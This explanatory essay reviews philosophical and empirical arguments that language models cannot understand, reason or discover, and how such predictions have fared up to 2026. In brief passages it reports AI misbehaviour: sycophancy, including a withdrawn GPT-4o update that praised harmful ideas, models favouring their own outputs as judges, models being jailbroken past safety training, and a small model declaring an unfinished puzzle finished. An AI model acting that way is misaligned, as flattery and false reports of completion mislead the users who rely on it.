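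### Can text carry meaning?

The failed prediction about arithmetic doesn't refute the thesis about meaning, because defenders of the thesis can say that arithmetic never required meaning. Bender and Koller make a similar argument about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. No performance can refute a thesis defended in this way. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that under Bender and Koller's definition, systems that deal only with form do not understand.

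The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and others. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains it as the view that language models join pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In that sense the phrase repeats the thesis. People also use it to say that models can only repeat and rearrange what they have read. If that claim implies that models cannot solve open problems in mathematics, the results of autumn 2026 refute it.

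Philosophers have challenged the thesis itself. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false. He has read that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, though Gödel did. When Luke repeats this, he is still saying something false about Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to the man himself. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm". If ants happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone.

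A language model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. Whether this is enough for the model's own words to refer depends on whether it belongs to the linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. To belong, it may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) doubts that inheriting words is enough for reference, but mentions a proposal that training on people's ratings gives a model a standard outside language. Even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model understands them.

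Another reply is that an internal model might represent part of the world by sharing its structure, as the Othello network's record represents the board. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is most convincing if words can get their content only through causal contact with things. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who worked out how the planets move without touching them. But one structure can match several things. For example, the Othello network's record would fit any other game with the same rules equally well.

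Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with pictures or interaction, so their thesis doesn't cover the many current models that also learn from images or rewards. Searle allows no such exception, because he thinks a camera would only give the man in the Chinese room more symbols.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. It has three premises and a conclusion:

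1. Let F be any consistent set of axioms and rules that a program can apply and that covers basic arithmetic. There is a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". F can't prove it, so it is true.
2. If a program could match a human mathematician, some F of this kind would capture everything the mathematician can prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F can't, so no program matches the mathematician.

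Gödel proved the first premise in 1931. The second requires the mathematician to be consistent, and we don't know that people are. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built a system for arithmetic that he thought was sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. A program that imitated a mathematician's mistakes might be inconsistent too, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so what matters is what they could establish in principle. But that describes an ideal mathematician, and a machine could equal real mathematicians without matching an ideal one.

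The third premise is the weakest. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and a program can prove that as well. To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F described everything a human mathematician can prove, it might be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no person can ever solve.

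Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't rule out any particular proof by a machine. Any finite list of true theorems can be proved in some consistent formal system F, so no record of results could refute the argument. Penrose also held that mathematical insight depends on a physical process that no computer can imitate. This view yields a prediction only if we also assume that finding deep proofs requires such insight. Claude runs on ordinary chips and built the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem, so Penrose's view and the added assumption can't both be right.

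### Landgrebe and Smith's complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), by Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, compares human-level artificial intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023), a review of the first edition, sets out the book's argument that the only way to build such an intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. The book holds that no mathematics can model complex systems such as the brain well enough, because averages lose essential information about them and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two.

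Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith infer that nobody could ever model such systems, when their book shows at most that nobody currently knows how. They say they mean the kind of impossibility that Turing proved for the halting problem, but they give no such proof. Instead they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whom they cite as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport suggests that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

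Rapaport also denies that a machine needs a perfect model of a brain. It only has to perform within the human range, and people manage with incomplete knowledge. No one can forecast whether it will rain in a given town in three months, but a simulation can still produce realistic weather. Likewise, a language model can't predict exactly what a particular person will say next, but it only has to produce sensible replies to hold a conversation.

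Unlike Searle, Landgrebe and Smith rule out observable things. They write that measurements of a complex system's behaviour give data to which "no predictive model can be made to fit". Human writing is the behaviour of such systems, yet language models predict it far better than chance. Transformers also predict from thousands of earlier tokens, so dependence on a long history does not in itself prevent prediction.

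Landgrebe and Smith also held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he doesn't think it understands what it is saying. Today's models converse about almost anything, with occasional mistakes. If "any" allows no mistakes, as Landgrebe and Smith could argue, people would fail too. Whether models can converse matters to their whole argument because they consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

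### Language without thought

A more recent argument uses evidence from neuroscience. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, describes an essay in The Verge by Benjamin Riley, who draws on a 2024 article in Nature by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. Brain scans show that people use different regions for language and for mathematical problems. Some people who have lost their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, follow nonverbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. Riley concludes that language is not the same as thought, and that there is little reason to expect better models of language to match human intelligence.

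The findings are good evidence that people can think without language, but they don't show that a system can't learn to think from language. Text records the results of people's thinking, and often the steps, so a network may have to carry out some of the same steps to predict it well. A transformer also has no part reserved for language that would limit it to grammar and vocabulary. A transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, which are not language, learned to keep track of the board.

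The neuroscience is about people, so by itself it does not rule out any behaviour by a machine. Riley also predicts that an AI system might "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but will never do more, because it is trapped in the vocabulary of its training data. If remixing excludes discovering anything new, the mathematics of autumn 2026 shows that he is wrong. If it includes any new result that can be stated in existing words, then nearly every theorem people have proved also counts as remixing.

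## How past claims of "never" have fared

Riley's prediction is one of many about what language models can't do, and a good number are now old enough to check. Queen and Zou (2026) made the broadest check so far in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, testing whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 newer models.

The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to the Russian science site TechInsider. Eight developers released the 20 models, small and large, between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original test on the newer models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then divided the line's value on 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if the ratio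 is 0.2 or less.

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. That finding would no longer hold once that rate fell to 11%. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation.

| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, bad arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, dropping a right answer when challenged |
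| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, inventing names of software packages, giving in to prompts that get round safety training |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own writing when they act as judges, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures at tasks with a right answer, which developers can reward. Further training can make other faults worse, such as flattery, which users may reward. TechInsider reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the updated model praised even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings.

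TechInsider gives an average lifespan of about 16 months, but that average covers only the effects that disappeared. About 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication. The shortest-lived was models' tendency to reason for too long about simple sums, which disappeared within about six weeks. A stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

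Few of the 50 findings were claims of impossibility. Walters and Wilder reported what ChatGPT did in 2023, and that is still true of the model they tested. Such a finding becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies, points out that writing "Large language models achieve 68%" turns an old result into a claim about a changing population. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the Stanford study, gives an example from April 2026. A paper in PLOS One concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but it tested only GPT-4o, from 2024, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

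The study measures how well a failure today predicts failure in a few years' time, and for tasks with a right answer it predicts rather badly. The 44% is not the rate at which claims of "never" fail, and it could be lower than that rate. One successful model refutes a "never", whereas a finding expires only when the trend across models has fallen by four fifths. Some of the weakened effects may already be absent from the best models.

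### LeCun's table

In January 2022, LeCun made a claim of "never" that was specific enough to check. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object lying on it obviously moves too, and that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000".

GPT-3.5, the text-trained model behind the first ChatGPT, could answer questions of this kind by the end of that year. Its training text predated the interview, so it had not learned the answer from LeCun's example. The prediction was wrong, and the premise about text probably was too. Hardly anyone writes down that objects on a table move with it, but people often write about trays, carts, friction and spilt drinks, and a network can combine these.

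To his credit, LeCun named both the fact and the kind of system, so his claim could be checked and shown to be wrong. His wider argument about physical skill does not depend on this example. A model may correctly describe what happens to a glass on a moving table and still be unable to control a robot carrying one.

### Marcus's two bets

In 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them. Other people soon raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied. In 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

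These predictions covered only seven years. Marcus attributed the difficulty to unusual situations, for which there is little training data, but wrote that he did not consider them "a literally unsolvable problem". He thought that the field would need methods besides deep learning, and that seven years might not be enough to invent them and make them work.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted the second bet. He and Marcus agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the outcome. Each task should take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring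 to each task is allowed, but ten separate systems would not count.

At these stakes, Brundage's side breaks even on average if AI has about a 91% chance of succeeding, and Marcus's side comes out ahead if the chance is any lower. A sceptic could therefore accept the bet while thinking that AI will probably succeed, and the two men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Four of the five tasks for 2029 are also among the ten for 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out the fifth, cooking, because they did not want the bet to depend on robotics. The verdicts below are provisional, since the judges have until at least the end of 2027.

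| Task | Deadline | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Some models can take in hours of video at once | Open |
| Do the same for a new novel | Both | A novel fits into one prompt, and newer models seldom miss facts in the middle of long texts | Probably met |
| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | 2027 | Invented facts on obscure subjects are rarer but have not gone | Open |
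| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2027 | Scores of 70% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2027 | The best models rarely invent citations in literature reviews | Close |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Agents complete software tasks that take people many hours | Undecidable as worded |
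| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2027 | Depends on the judges' taste | Undecidable as worded |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2027 | Depends on the judges' taste | Undecidable as worded |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | 2027 | Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem | Undecidable as worded |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Both | OpenAI's system put its own Navier–Stokes solution into Lean in 17 hours | Close |
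| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2029 | The best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simpler tasks with a simulated robot | Unmet |

"Bug-free" is hard to verify because testing cannot prove that a program has no bugs left. A plain description of the program also leaves room to argue about what counts as a bug. Few programmers have ever written 10,000 lines without one, so a strict judge would fail nearly all of them.

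The task about discoveries has a different problem. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and settling an old question, as Claude did, may not count as changing a paradigm. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore agree on every fact about that result and still disagree about whether it meets the task.

Marcus and Brundage later made the proof task more precise, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The system gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and has to succeed with all of them. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that the system can reach with a limited amount of extra reading. This standard is very strict, since a system that handles 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that handles 99% would pass 82%.

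Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, Brundage still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery to reach eight, so that bet may depend on judgments of taste. Marcus is more likely to lose his older bet. Success on the film, novel and proof tasks would be enough, even if no robot could work in a kitchen, and a single general-purpose model can attempt all three.

Any score taken before the deadline is unfair to the sceptic, though, because a prediction that something won't happen by a given date can be proved wrong early but can't be confirmed until that date has passed. The deadlines for some predictions of success have already passed. Musk said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he said much the same every year. In 2022 Marcus guaranteed that Musk would not ship Level 5 cars that year or the next. Marcus was right, and there were still none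 in November 2026.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple reported failures that many readers took as proof of a limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because the questions may be in the training text. They used four puzzles instead, whose size they could increase step by step while a program checked every move:

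- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

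Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the main models. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models.

Two findings made the collapse seem due to more than the puzzles' difficulty. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy did not improve. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

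In Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, although Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a computer program in 1957. He now considered the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach general intelligence "truly remote". He saw the result as another example of a weakness he had described since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He also admitted that many people make mistakes with eight discs.

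The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began partly as a joke, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. One of its two main objections is that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. A Tower of Hanoi solution with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits into 64,000 tokens? |
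|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with little room for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

From 13 discs on, the models could not have passed, however well they reasoned. But, as Lawsen concedes, they collapsed at around eight or nine, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit. He thinks they chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Such a choice would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter, and why supplying the method did not help, since the method does not shorten the list.

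Claude's results give some support to the idea that accumulating slips were not the only cause of its failures. If it had made slips at a constant rate and solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles, which take twice as many moves. It solved almost none. Either deciding to stop or losing track of the discs would produce such a sudden drop. Stopping early does not explain all of the errors, though, because Claude went wrong before its 50th move with 12 discs but got about 100 moves right with 10.

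Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. The revised paper uses only solvable sizes and reports that Claude still failed with three pairs, typically after about four of the 11 moves required.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This is a different test from Apple's. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so writing a correct one is evidence that a model knows the method, but not that it can follow the method for 255 moves without help.

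### What later tests found

A July 2025 retest, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated these explanations better. It split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches so that no answer was long. The models still struggled at around eight discs, so output length was not the whole explanation. On River Crossing, they solved solvable puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large need a boat that holds at least four, which allows an easy routine where two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is separated from their agent. A puzzle with 100 pairs can therefore be easier than one with three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

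Small models can fail much earlier. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. Its first 22 moves were right, but on the 23rd it put a larger disc on a smaller one. Its answer ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was finished, although the solution takes at least 127 moves. Neither a token limit nor an unsolvable puzzle can explain these errors.

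The clearest answer to the claim of a barrier came in November 2025, when Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI Lab solved the puzzle with 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model the method and the current position, and the model returned a single move, which further calls voted on. A surrounding program passed the new position to the next call.

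The result shows that a language model can follow the method a million times in a row when something else keeps the record, much as a person would use a real set of pegs instead of imagining one. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could write out a million moves in one answer. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, had told Marcus that the point was that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits. But if the process works for a million moves in one setup and fails after 50 in another, the failures reflect the setup as well as the model.

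Apple's measurements were mostly sound for the Tower of Hanoi, and they were useful to anyone who relied on those models for long exact procedures. But people inferred too much from them. The experiment tested a handful of models from one year on four puzzles, without tools. A barrier for language models in general would also have to hold for later models and for models that can write things down outside their answer. To conclude anything about general intelligence, Marcus needed a further premise, that a generally intelligent system must carry out such procedures unaided, which few people can do.

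### How much should the record count?

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that researchers have a "poor track record" of predicting what language models could never do. He adds that some of these predictions were false when people made them, because an existing model could already do the task. He includes himself in this criticism. Until about 2021, he regarded language models as toys and thought that predicting the next token could never produce a model of the world or more than a few coherent paragraphs. He discloses that he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the piece.

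For several reasons, the record looks worse for the sceptics than it is, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the next such claim will fail too.

People write about a claim of "never" when a model refutes it, but a true claim has no comparable event to report. Suppose critics make 100 such claims and half of them are true. If language models do 30 of the 50 possible tasks within four years, the record will show 30 refutations and no confirmations, even though half the claims were right. Of the 70 claims left, 50 are true, or 71%, so a claim that has survived serious attempts deserves more confidence than it did at the start.

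Critics also tend to choose tasks that models can almost do, because failures at much harder tasks, such as running a hospital, are less interesting. These near misses are the tasks that the next model is most likely to do. Developers may also fix a famous failure, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", without fixing the general weakness. And the refutations are not independent. Training with rewards for correct, checkable answers probably overturned many claims about arithmetic, logic and code at once, so the refutations are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

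Even so, a claim is weak if its only support is that current models fail. The Stanford results cover findings that were widely cited at the time, and four fifths of those findings have expired or weakened. Someone who makes a new claim on the same basis should expect similar odds, unless they can say what makes this failure different. The record matters much less for a claim with independent support. For example, the failure of other predictions doesn't make it any more likely that a model will someday write out every move for 300 discs.

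Carlini makes a similar distinction. Physics explains why nobody could reach the moon by building taller towers or better balloons, but he knows of no such law for language models, only a series of things people expected them not to do. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now the least impressive result that would change their mind. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name tasks that people find trivial but no model would soon manage, and gave the models a 70% chance of succeeding.

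In March 2025, Carlini thought it possible that language models would outdo experts at most intellectual work of economic value within three to five years, and also possible that they would only get somewhat better and cheaper. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way of further progress, but had "no earthly idea" what. People who extrapolate from success also have a poor record. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky's forecast from the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away.

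His example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's budget was 0.1% of federal spending in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and astronauts had walked on the moon by the end of the 1960s. An observer in the middle of that decade could reasonably have expected bases on Mars. Within about five years, however, NASA's share of the budget had halved, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Progress had depended on ever larger sums, and it stalled because the public stopped paying them, not because of any change in the laws of physics.

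Carlini wrote that models helping to train their successors would be a sign of continued growth, and that more disappointing releases like GPT-4.5 would be a sign of a plateau. He also doubted that investors would provide hundreds of billions of dollars without clear benefits. Twenty-one months later, all of these signs favour growth, and investors have kept paying. But progress now depends on far more money than it did when he wrote, and no one can tell from a test score how long investors will keep providing it.
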